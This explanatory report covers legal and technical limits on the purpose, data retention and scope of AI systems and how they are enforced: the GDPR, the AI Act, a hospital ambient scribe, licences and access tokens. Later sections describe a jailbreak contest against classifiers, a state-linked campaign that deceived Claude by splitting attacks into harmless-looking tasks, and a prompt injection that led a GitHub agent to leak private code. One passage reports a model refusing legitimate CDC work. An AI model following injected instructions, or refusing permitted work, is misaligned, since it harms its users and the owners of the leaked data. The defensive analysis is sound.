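# Limits on the purpose, data retention and scope of AI systems, and the testing of shutdown mechanisms

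## What the limits are and who sets them

An AI system is software that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. Lawmakers, the companies that build these systems and the organisations that use them can all set limits on them, and four kinds of limit recur. Purpose limitation allows an organisation to use data or a model only for purposes it stated in advance or compatible ones. A retention period is how long an organisation keeps data before deleting them; the law may set a minimum, a maximum or both. A scope limit restricts where, when or for whom a system may operate. A stop mechanism is any means of slowing, restricting, suspending or shutting down a running system.

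### The four limits in a hospital

A hospital that buys an ambient scribe needs limits on its purpose, data retention and scope, and a tested way to shut it down. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note or letter for the clinician to check. Clinicians in England's public health service, the NHS, already use such tools. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* is the national guidance on handling the data. The UK's data protection regulator contributed to it, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

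The purpose limit for the scribe could be a single sentence: the hospital and the tool's supplier may use the recordings only for the care of the patient in the room. The NHS guidance covers only that use. Research and the development or training of new AI products come under different requirements. For individual care, a hospital can rely on the patient's implied consent without asking for explicit permission, but a company would need another legal ground to train its next product on the same recordings.

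Once the clinician has signed off the summary, the hospital can delete the recording and the transcript and keep only the summary, for as long as it keeps the health record. NHS England allows a hospital to keep the originals longer if it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. However, in the wording NHS England suggests, clinicians promise patients without exception that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes, so a hospital that keeps audio for monitoring has to change the wording. If a patient asks for a copy of the data, or disputes its accuracy and asks the hospital to restrict its use, the hospital has to keep the data until it has dealt with the request.

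A scope limit might restrict an AI scribe to outpatient clinics, trained staff and patients who have not declined its use. NHS England requires clinicians to tell patients about the scribe at the start of the session and not to use it on anyone who does not want it. Clinicians may also leave it off during a highly sensitive conversation. Limits can also cover time. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* limits pilots to four months.

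The stop mechanism has to work at more than one level. In the consulting room, it must prevent the scribe from processing speech after a patient objects, and NHS England wants hospitals to make sure the product can do this when they buy it. Clinicians should also be ready to write their own summaries. This fallback matters as much as the stop mechanism, because a hospital that cannot work without the scribe will hesitate to turn it off. The hospital also needs a way to suspend the scribe on every ward, for instance after a faulty update, and the company or a regulator may need to take it out of use everywhere.

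### Statement, enforcement and check

Writing a limit down does not make it hold. It needs a statement precise enough to separate a breach from a permitted use, something that enforces it, and a check by which somebody can find out whether it holds. For the scribe, these might be:

| Limit | Statement | Enforcement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Care of the recorded patient only | Contract term against training on recordings; fixed output templates | Hospital audits what the company does with the data |
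| Retention | Delete audio and transcript after sign-off | Automatic deletion in the product | Search of every storage location, including the company's, for old recordings |
| Scope | Outpatient clinics, trained staff, patients who have not declined | Accounts for trained staff only; recording off until a clinician starts it | Comparison of usage records with recorded objections |
| Stop | Staff can halt one session; the hospital can suspend the tool everywhere | A control in the product, and accounts that the hospital can revoke | Staff operate the control on a set date and work without the tool |

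Legislators set the broadest limits, but the company behind an AI system often writes the most consequential one, the system's intended purpose. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, ties the intended purpose to the company's instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. A company therefore cannot safely state a narrow purpose in its manual and advertise a broader one.

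A few words in such a statement can decide which laws apply. In July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, published guidance on scribes. According to NHS England's letter to hospitals, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), some products are not medical devices if their sole intended purpose is to transcribe and summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Products that a company intends for diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are medical devices. The Royal College of Physicians, the doctors' professional body, objected in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, pointing out that the tools interpret and prioritise as well as transcribe. The objection has force, because deciding what to leave out when summarising a consultation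 is partly a clinical judgement.

Enforcement is partly technical and partly a matter of staff conduct. Many scribes are built on a large language model, which learns from text to produce text and will follow instructions that its makers did not plan for. NHS England warns that a clinician could unintentionally take a scribe beyond its intended purpose by asking it for feedback on the consultation. The company can reduce the risk by restricting the format of the output, and the hospital can add training and a rule against unapproved apps. Regulators also have legal powers, and courts settle what a disputed statement means.

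How reliable a check is depends largely on who does it. NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England only does a preliminary check that their submissions are complete, so a place on the registry is closer to a statement by the company than to a test of it. Hospitals can check more reliably using their own monitoring data, which NHS England wants them to collect and analyse independently of the manufacturer. They can also write a right of audit into the contract, and the July letter asks for contract rights that last through each update of the AI model. Inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, the regulator of health and social care in England, may examine how a hospital deploys the technology. EU law adds conformity assessment bodies, which are outside organisations that test, certify and inspect products.

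### Data, model and system

A limit also has to specify what it applies to, and laws often word this loosely. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The AI Act makes much the same distinction. According to its preamble, quoted in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, models are essential components of systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

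In the hospital, the data are the recordings, transcripts and notes. The model is the trained component that turns speech into text or text into a summary, and the scribe's supplier may well have licensed it from another company. The system is the product on the clinician's screen, with its microphone, templates and link to the patient record. A rule that the hospital must delete recordings applies to the data. If the company has already trained a model on them, deleting the files does not change the model's parameters. If the hospital switches the product off, the same model can keep running in other hospitals. A new model can also change how the scribe behaves, even if nobody at the hospital has changed a setting.

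In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, over how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI made additional disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the ban and the remedy both applied to the service, while the disputed data may already have become embedded in the model, where the remedy could not affect it.

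A company can also use the distinction to defend itself. Clearview AI, an American face recognition company that built its system on up to three billion images, argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of numerical face descriptions. It continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, though Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law. The system was the right target in a Chinese case, where a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material because the components they had added around the model had drawn it out.

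### The GDPR

The European Union's (2016) General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. It binds controllers, who decide why and how to process such data, and processors, who handle the data on a controller's behalf. It applies to any controller or processor with an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place, so it still binds a Dublin hospital whose scribe runs on American servers. It also applies to organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. English hospitals follow a close national version, the UK GDPR.

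NHS England wants the hospital to be the data controller for the scribe and to give the supplier clear instructions on storage and retention. These roles depend on what each party does as well as on the contract. A supplier that determines a significant portion of the purposes and means of the processing may become a joint controller and share the legal responsibility.

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles. Controllers must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. They must collect the data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" (quoted in *Data Protection Principles*, by Malta's regulator, the IDPC) and must not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Compatibility is a separate legal test. Controllers must also limit the data to what is necessary for the purpose, keep them accurate and secure, and store them in identifiable form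 only for as long as the purpose requires. The principles don't set a number of days. *Principles of Data Protection*, by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, asks for "a strict minimum", which a controller such as a hospital has to turn into a period it can defend.

The last principle, accountability, makes the controller responsible for complying with all the others and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance", according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Principles relating to processing of personal data*. A hospital that tells patients it deletes their recordings must therefore keep evidence that it does.

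### The AI Act and its dates

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its main roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The scribe's supplier is a provider and the hospital is a deployer. A hospital that built a scribe and put it into service under its own name would be both.

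The Act bans some practices outright, requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and imposes its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Most systems face no requirements under the Act; an estimate made when it was first proposed was 85%. Draft guidelines from the European Commission describe two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers products that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, and need a third-party assessment. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

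A scribe could be classed as high-risk or not, depending on what it does. If it only writes up notes, it resembles the tools for user assistance and service efficiency that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes from the category of safety components. If it suggests diagnoses, it is probably a medical device, and it is high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment. The British ruling in the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* covers only Great Britain, so it does not settle the question for Dublin.

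Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, record logs and provide for human oversight, which includes a means of stopping the system. These duties are law, but they do not yet apply. They were due on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the same dates:

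| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already applicable |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
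| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products under Annex I |

Even then, the new duties will not apply to many older systems. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Whether a scribe stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new language model inside the same product counts as a significant change.

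The GDPR still applies alongside these rules, and the Omnibus leaves it intact apart from narrow exceptions. One exception combines a purpose limit with a retention period. Scribes may work less well for some accents, and a provider may need sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to test for this bias. The European Union now permits providers to use such data for this purpose where it is strictly necessary and other data will not do. The provider may not pass the data on, must record why it needed them, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

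National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model they use. It can impose fines, which the Court of Justice of the European Union may cancel, reduce or increase. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

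## Limiting the purpose of data and models

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires that personal data be collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. In practice, the purpose must be narrow enough to show which processing it covers, the controller must state it openly, and the law must allow it. A purpose such as "improving our services" is normally too vague.

Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning Under the GDPR*, question whether "machine learning" is specific enough to define a purpose, because people need to be able to foresee what will happen to their data. They treat training, validating and applying a model as legally distinct stages, each of which may involve a change of purpose. For example, a shop that collects an address to deliver a parcel and later uses it to train a recommender system is using it for a new purpose.

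### The compatibility test

A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose can skip the compatibility test if the person consents to the new use or if EU or national law provides for it. Otherwise it must consider the five factors in Article 6(4). The table applies them to a scribe supplier that wants to train its next product on recordings a hospital made for patient care.

| Factor | Recordings reused to train a new scribe |
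|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Fairly close, though the benefit goes to later patients |
| Context of collection, including the relationship between the parties | Against: patients were speaking to a clinician in confidence |
| Nature of the data | Against: health data have special protection |
| Possible consequences for the people whose data they are | Small if the data stay secure, serious if the model later repeats what a patient said |
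| Safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes | In favour, although a voice is harder to disguise than a name |

Article 6(4) doesn't weight the factors or set a threshold for meeting them, and controllers carry out the assessment themselves. This is one reason Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, call the principle "rather toothless" in practice. They add that it weakens further when data are reused several times. Funta and Kohlenz want regulators to read the article strictly, as allowing only limited flexibility.

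British law now differs slightly because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced a list of purposes that count as compatible. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has updated its guidance to match. The law firm RPC's summary, *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026), advises businesses to specify purposes and document compatibility more rigorously.

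Article 5(1)(b) makes an exception for further use in scientific or historical research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, which it treats as compatible with the original purpose. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, and PANELFIT's guidance for researchers, *Purpose limitation*, singles out data minimisation, which means using no more data than the research needs. A hospital could therefore study old recordings for signs of depression without showing that this use is compatible under the five factors, although it would still need a lawful basis for using health data. The exception does not control what happens to an anonymous model the study produces.

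### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR's purpose limit no longer applies to data once they are anonymous. Whether a trained model can be anonymous is harder to determine, because a model usually holds parameters rather than records that can be looked up. National regulators had no common position on this until the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings them together, issued its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) at the Irish authority's request.

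According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and researchers have shown that they can sometimes extract it. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it or obtain such data by querying it, even by accident, is insignificant for every person in the training data. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, time and available technology. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to withstand more attacks than one that only a company's employees can access.

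The developer has to supply evidence that the anonymisation was effective. Regulators can look at how it selected and filtered the data, whether it used privacy-preserving training methods, and how the model performed in tests. In a membership inference test, for example, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. The EDPB cautions that passing a test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If the documentation does not let a regulator confirm that the anonymisation was effective, the regulator may find that the developer has breached the accountability principle.

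The opinion also covers models that a company trained unlawfully. If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, regulators decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. The breach counts against a company that relies on legitimate interests. This legal ground allows processing without consent if the company has a lawful interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. If a different company runs the model, it should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement.

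If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. Regulators can still act against the original processing, with measures ranging from a fine to, in some cases, an order to erase the model. This creates a slightly odd incentive, because good anonymisation protects the people in the training data but also means the GDPR no longer limits the model to the purpose for which they gave their data. The opinion notes that Article 6(4) may be relevant to AI models, but it does not analyse the compatibility test.

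### Intended purpose in the AI Act

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use for which it is intended, including the specific context and conditions of use. This differs from purpose under the GDPR, which concerns the reason for collecting the data. The intended purpose largely determines whether a system is high-risk, and so which duties apply.

Someone other than the provider can change that purpose. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it modifies a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The clause expressly includes general-purpose systems. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applications could therefore take on the provider's duties, such as managing risks, keeping technical documentation and assessing whether the system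 conforms to the Act.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to cooperate with the new provider and share the necessary information. It does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers thus have a reason to write an explicit limit into their terms. Article 25 determines who is responsible for a change of purpose but does not forbid the change.

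### The case for a purpose limit on models

Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, argue that data protection law and the AI Act leave a gap. Data protection law governs the collection of training data and, later, the use of a model on a particular person, while the AI Act governs the product. The trained model falls in the gap, and its owner can copy it, sell it or merge it into another model. If the model is anonymous, no purpose limit applies when they do so. Likewise, anyone who obtains an anonymised training set can use it to train a new model for a different purpose.

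They give three ethical reasons for closing the gap. The first is trust. Patients who volunteer recordings for medical research do not expect an insurer to profit from them, and may stop volunteering if one does. They cite reports that UK Biobank, a large collection of health data, had shared anonymised data with insurance companies.

Their second reason is the power that a model gives its owner. The owner of a model that can estimate a medical condition from a voice can do so for almost anyone, and they want the law to control that ability before anybody uses it. The third is the privacy of the people the model is later used on. These people need not appear in the training data, so when a few hundred patients agree to take part in a study, they can reduce the privacy of everyone else. Consent cannot solve this, because the patients can consent only for themselves.

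Their proposal has two rules:

- **For models:** a model may be trained, used and transferred only for the purposes for which its training data were collected.
- **For training data:** anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove why the data were originally collected, and both the training and the use of the model must follow those purposes.

Both rules would apply to anonymous data. To enforce them, anyone who trains or reuses a model would first trace the purpose of the data and assess how others might misuse the model. If this assessment found a possible high-risk use, the developer would have to register the model in a public database and, before releasing it openly, obtain a decision from a supervisory authority. The authority could instead require hosted access, which lets users query the model but not download it. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) later suggested in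 a talk that the AI Act's existing database could hold the register.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier leave unclear how strict the limit on models would be. Their rule permits use "only" for the original purposes, but elsewhere they accept compatible uses. Allowing compatible uses would bring back much of the elasticity they criticise in the GDPR. The effect of a strict standard would depend on how broadly the developer may word the purpose. Their example, "medical care", would allow a hospital to adapt a depression model to detect dementia, while "detecting depression" would not.

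Tracing is also difficult because developers often combine data from many sources and build new models on old ones, and anonymisation may remove the details that would reveal where a record came from. Backward tracing would probably work best for well-documented collections such as clinical studies, where the argument from trust is also strongest.

### From the clinic to the job interview

The Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier project illustrates the gap with a model that detects depression from speech. Researchers train it on recordings of volunteer psychiatric patients, and the model later reaches a company that builds software to evaluate job interviews.

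The GDPR applies in full when the researchers collect the recordings. The recordings and diagnoses are health data, and the researchers must state a purpose, such as better psychiatric diagnosis. If they passed the identifiable recordings to the recruitment company, the transfer would need a legal ground and would almost certainly fail the compatibility test, since screening applicants has no real link with treating patients. Even then, the test's fourth factor covers only the consequences for the patients whose data the controller is reusing, not for the applicants who might miss out on a job.

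Next, the researchers anonymise the recordings and train the model. The GDPR covers the anonymisation, because it processes personal data, but not the anonymous data that results. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier assume that the model is anonymous too. After the EDPB's opinion, this is a lot to assume, particularly for a model trained on voices. If the researchers cannot show that the chance of extracting a patient's data is insignificant, the GDPR still applies to the model and they cannot freely sell it. The gap is therefore narrower than it looked when Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier circulated their paper in January 2024, but it remains for a classifier that really is anonymous.

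The researchers then sell the anonymous model. The GDPR does not apply to the sale. The AI Act does not prevent it, because the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research and places its high-risk duties on systems. A contract or funding condition might restrict how the buyer uses the model, but neither law requires one.

The recruitment company builds the model into a product and sells it to employers, which makes it a provider under the Act's ordinary definition, without relying on Article 25. Systems for evaluating job candidates are on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, and the exemption for systems that pose little risk does not cover those that profile people. From 2 December 2027, the company will have to manage risks, examine its data for bias and, where the training data are personal, document the purpose for which they were originally collected. But the Act does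 not require the new purpose to match the original one, so the company could satisfy the documentation duty by accurately recording that the data came from psychiatric patients who volunteered for research.

Article 25 becomes relevant if the researchers sell a finished diagnostic product to clinics and an employer uses it on applicants, but its wording fits this case awkwardly. Article 25(1)(c) covers only systems that were not already high-risk, and a product that diagnoses depression is probably a medical device and may already be high-risk. Article 25(1)(b) covers substantial modifications of high-risk systems, which the Act defines to include changes that alter the intended purpose. An employer that left the software untouched could argue that it had modified nothing, but it would still breach the separate duty to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, once that duty applies.

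The GDPR applies again at the interview. The applicant's recording is personal data, and an estimate that the applicant is depressed is health data. The employer needs a legal ground for using them, and consent is a weak one when refusing may end the application. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission takes this to include recruitment. It is debatable whether depression, as a diagnosis, counts as an emotion. Equality law may also protect the applicant. None of these protections depends on what the patients agreed to, but applicants can use them only if they discover what the software estimated.

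Article 25 therefore closes only part of the gap. It makes someone responsible when a change of purpose turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, but it does not restrict the transfer of a model or affect new uses that are not high-risk. For example, Annex III includes life and health insurance but not car insurance, so Article 25 would probably not apply to an insurer that used a model trained on patients' written records to set car premiums. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, writing before the final text of the Act was public, feared that open-source release would let dangerous applications escape regulation. That criticism is now weaker, because the final exemption for open-source systems does not extend to high-risk ones.

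### Models with no single purpose

Developers of general-purpose models may object that they cannot state a purpose. The same language model can translate a letter, write code or summarise a consultation, and developers do not know during training which of these their customers will want.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, answered this objection in guidance first issued in 2024. If the developer already knows how the model will be used, that use determines the purpose of training. If the developer does not yet know, the CNIL accepts a purpose that names both the type of system, such as a large language model, and the functions that are technically feasible, such as answering questions, translating and summarising. Giving the purpose only as "developing generative AI" is not enough. The CNIL also encourages developers to name the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions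 they have excluded by design, and the conditions under which others may use the model.

The ICO consulted on the same problem from February to April 2024, as Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Consultation on purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle* records. The ICO considered developing a model and building an application on it to be separate purposes, each needing its own explanation. A developer that relies on a very broad purpose will struggle to show which processing that purpose covers. Even early on, the developer should consider what the model will be able to do and what kinds of product may result. The ICO kept this position in its December 2024 response.

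The EDPB's opinion similarly advises regulators to expect some detail even when a developer cannot yet name a model's final use. This detail should cover the type of model, its expected functions and the context already known, including whether the developer plans to sell the model and whether it is mainly for research or commerce.

These answers make the GDPR workable for general-purpose models, but they also weaken purpose limits, because a list of functions doesn't specify how a model will be used. A model that can "classify text" can sort hospital referrals or reject job applicants, and both uses fall within the stated purpose. The list helps a regulator judge whether the developer needed particular training data. Limits on what customers do with the model have to come from later controllers and from the developer's usage policies and licences.

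Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule for models has the opposite problem. A rule that confined a model to the purposes for which its training data were collected would, if read literally, prohibit most large language models, because people wrote the text on the web for many reasons, rarely with AI training in mind. Registration and hosted access could still apply to these models, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect exceptionally large models to need registration. But these requirements would be closer to licensing than to purpose limitation.

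### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may soon make it easier to train AI on personal data. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Unlike the part on the AI Act, the part on data protection is still under negotiation. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026.

The Council's text would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the article would state that developers and operators of AI systems and models may process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on this legal basis, but its use for training is disputed, and the new article would settle the dispute in their favour.

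The privacy group noyb is much more critical of the text. In noyb's *AI*, published two days after the vote, its founder, Max Schrems, calls the change a "digital expropriation". The group argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even for data that people entered in chats or on social media decades ago. The Council added references to the right to object and to the duty to take organisational measures, but noyb correctly points out that both apply anyway. Whether companies' interests would automatically prevail depends on whether companies would still have to weigh them against people's rights in each case, as the EDPB's opinion currently requires.

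A new legal ground would leave Article 5(1)(b) formally in force, so a company that collected messages to run a chat service would still be changing the purpose if it trained a model on them. But in practice, an express permission for AI training would make it easier to argue that the change is acceptable, and the compatibility test is flexible enough to allow that argument.

The Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council would keep the existing one. A narrower definition could have placed more training data, and perhaps more models, outside the GDPR.

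None of this is law yet, because the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the camps in the Parliament were far apart in early October, and KIberblick expects the Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. Until the Council and the Parliament agree, companies that train models on personal data in the EU have to work with the current GDPR and the EDPB's reading of it.

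## Enforcing limits on use: contracts, licences and access controls

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets what customers may do with a general-purpose model, so much of that control falls to the company that supplies it. The supplier can write terms of use, attach a licence to a downloadable model, or restrict what software can access. An organisation that runs a database can require users to justify each search.

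### Usage policies

A usage policy is the part of a provider's contract that lists forbidden uses, and by itself it is only a promise by the user. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the American company Anthropic backs up its policy for the commercial version of Claude, its language model. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and it runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene.

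Enforcement begins with deciding who gets an account. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by entities in countries where it does not offer its services, including China. These checks deter casual misuse, but a determined customer can go through a reseller or a front company.

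Once a customer has an account, the provider relies mainly on classifiers, models that score prompts and answers for signs of forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested classifiers that Anthropic had trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attack prompts against a Claude model from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but the guarded model needed about 24% more computing. In a public contest soon afterwards, four participants still got past all eight levels of questions.

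Classifiers are well suited to enforcing limits on content, such as a ban on instructions for making a chemical weapon. Limits on purpose are harder to enforce, because the same request can serve a permitted use or a forbidden one. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told Claude it was doing defensive security testing, and split its attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic noticed the pattern in September 2025, closed the accounts over the following ten days and warned the targets. It found the pattern by looking across many requests, and a provider's ability to do this depends on how long it stores prompts.

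A provider can suspend an account quickly and without going to court, but the user can open another, switch to a competitor or keep using what the model has already produced. Providers also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to fix this.

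### Licences for downloadable models

A developer that lets people download a model can no longer control its use through user accounts and classifiers, but it can attach a licence that forbids certain uses. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. The licence forbids using the model to give medical advice or to predict whether someone will commit a crime, and anyone who distributes a modified version must include the same restrictions.

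Licences that restrict how software and AI models may be used are common. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories that had adopted one by the end of 2023. Adoption is weak evidence of compliance, however. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, into the applications built on them. In 35.5% of these steps from model to application, programmers released the result under a permissive licence that dropped the original restrictions, so the next user would not see them. Many of these programmers had probably never read the restrictions.

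There is little evidence that anyone enforces the clauses. A developer cannot tell when somebody runs a downloaded model, so it usually learns of a breach from a publication or a journalist. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, whose policy forbade military use. Meta said that the use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the copy. A developer can also waive its own limits at any time, as Meta did days later when it allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

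A developer can sue for breach of the licence if it can find the user and a court with power over them. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's parameters. If it does not, the developer must rely on contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. Some developers have dropped use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek included them in the licence for its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which has none.

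### Access tokens for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by operating other software, for example by reading a calendar and sending messages. An agent that has the user's password can do everything the user can. OAuth, a standard that most large online services support, lets the user grant narrower access. The agent requests named permissions, called scopes, and the user approves them. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent presents with each request. The service checks the token each time and refuses any request that is outside the approved scopes or made after the token expires.

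A hospital could, for example, give a booking agent a one-hour token that lets it read clinic calendars and create appointments. If the agent tried to open a patient's notes, the records system would block and log the attempt. This limit holds even if the agent misinterprets its instructions, which is a large advantage over a usage policy. The hospital could also revoke the token without switching off the agent's other functions.

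An access token blocks only what its scopes exclude. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on agents connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An attacker posted a message containing hidden instructions in a public project. When the project's owner asked an agent to review its messages, the agent followed the instructions and published information from the owner's private projects. GitHub allowed this because the agent's token covered both the public and private projects. A token limited to the public project would have stopped the attack.

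Tokens can also be stolen, and most services accept a token from whoever presents it. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product from Salesloft, and used them to copy customer records from more than 700 organisations. The copying went on for about ten days before Salesloft and Salesforce, which hosted the records, revoked the tokens. Short expiry times limit this kind of damage unless the attacker also obtains the longer-lived refresh token that an application uses to renew its access.

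Even a well-chosen access token controls only what an agent can open and change. An agent with permission to read patients' addresses can use them to arrange transport or to compile a marketing list, and the records system receives the same request in both cases.

### Asking for a reason: licence-plate searches

Some database operators try to close this gap by asking users why they are searching. The largest trial of the idea is in American police networks of automated licence-plate readers. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software reads the plates and stores them with the time and place. Flock Safety, which runs one of the biggest networks, lets police forces share their cameras, so an officer in Texas can search records from Illinois. The officer has to enter a reason, which the system records in an audit log with the name of the police force.

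In May 2025 the news outlet 404 Media published an analysis of a log that researchers had obtained from police in Danville, Illinois, through a public records request. It found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police across the country had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Illinois law forbids the use of the state's plate data for immigration enforcement. Days later, the outlet reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records published that October by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, showed that deputies had opened a death investigation and discussed charges with prosecutors.

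Researchers then found routes that bypassed the reason field. The University of Washington's Center for Human Rights, in *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), reported that at least eight police forces in Washington State had shared their cameras directly with the US Border Patrol. The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten forces that had not explicitly agreed to it. In early 2026 the police in Mountain View, California, switched off their cameras after discovering that outside agencies had searched them through sharing settings that the department said it had not approved.

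In June 2025, Flock removed police forces in Illinois, California and Virginia from its national search tool. It also introduced a filter that blocks searches in those states if the stated reason contains terms linked to a banned purpose. In August, Flock paused its pilot projects with federal agencies after an Illinois audit found that US Customs and Border Protection had been able to search the state's data. It later added a drop-down list of offences.

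Removing a state from the national tool is the strongest of these measures, because it does not depend on what an officer types. The filter is much weaker because, as the EFF pointed out, an officer can enter "investigation" instead of "immigration". Officers have also lied about their reasons. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, searched for his former girlfriend and her new partner 228 times in 2023 and 2024, giving reasons that included a missing child. The filter may also make abuse harder to discover, since the journalists found the immigration searches only because officers had described them honestly.

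A better check would compare each reason with a case file, which requires a case number and an auditor who can open the file. But the police own the log, and outsiders usually see it only if they ask for it. Sanctions have mostly been against whole forces, which can lose access or be sued. California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for sharing plate data with forces in other states.

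### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon
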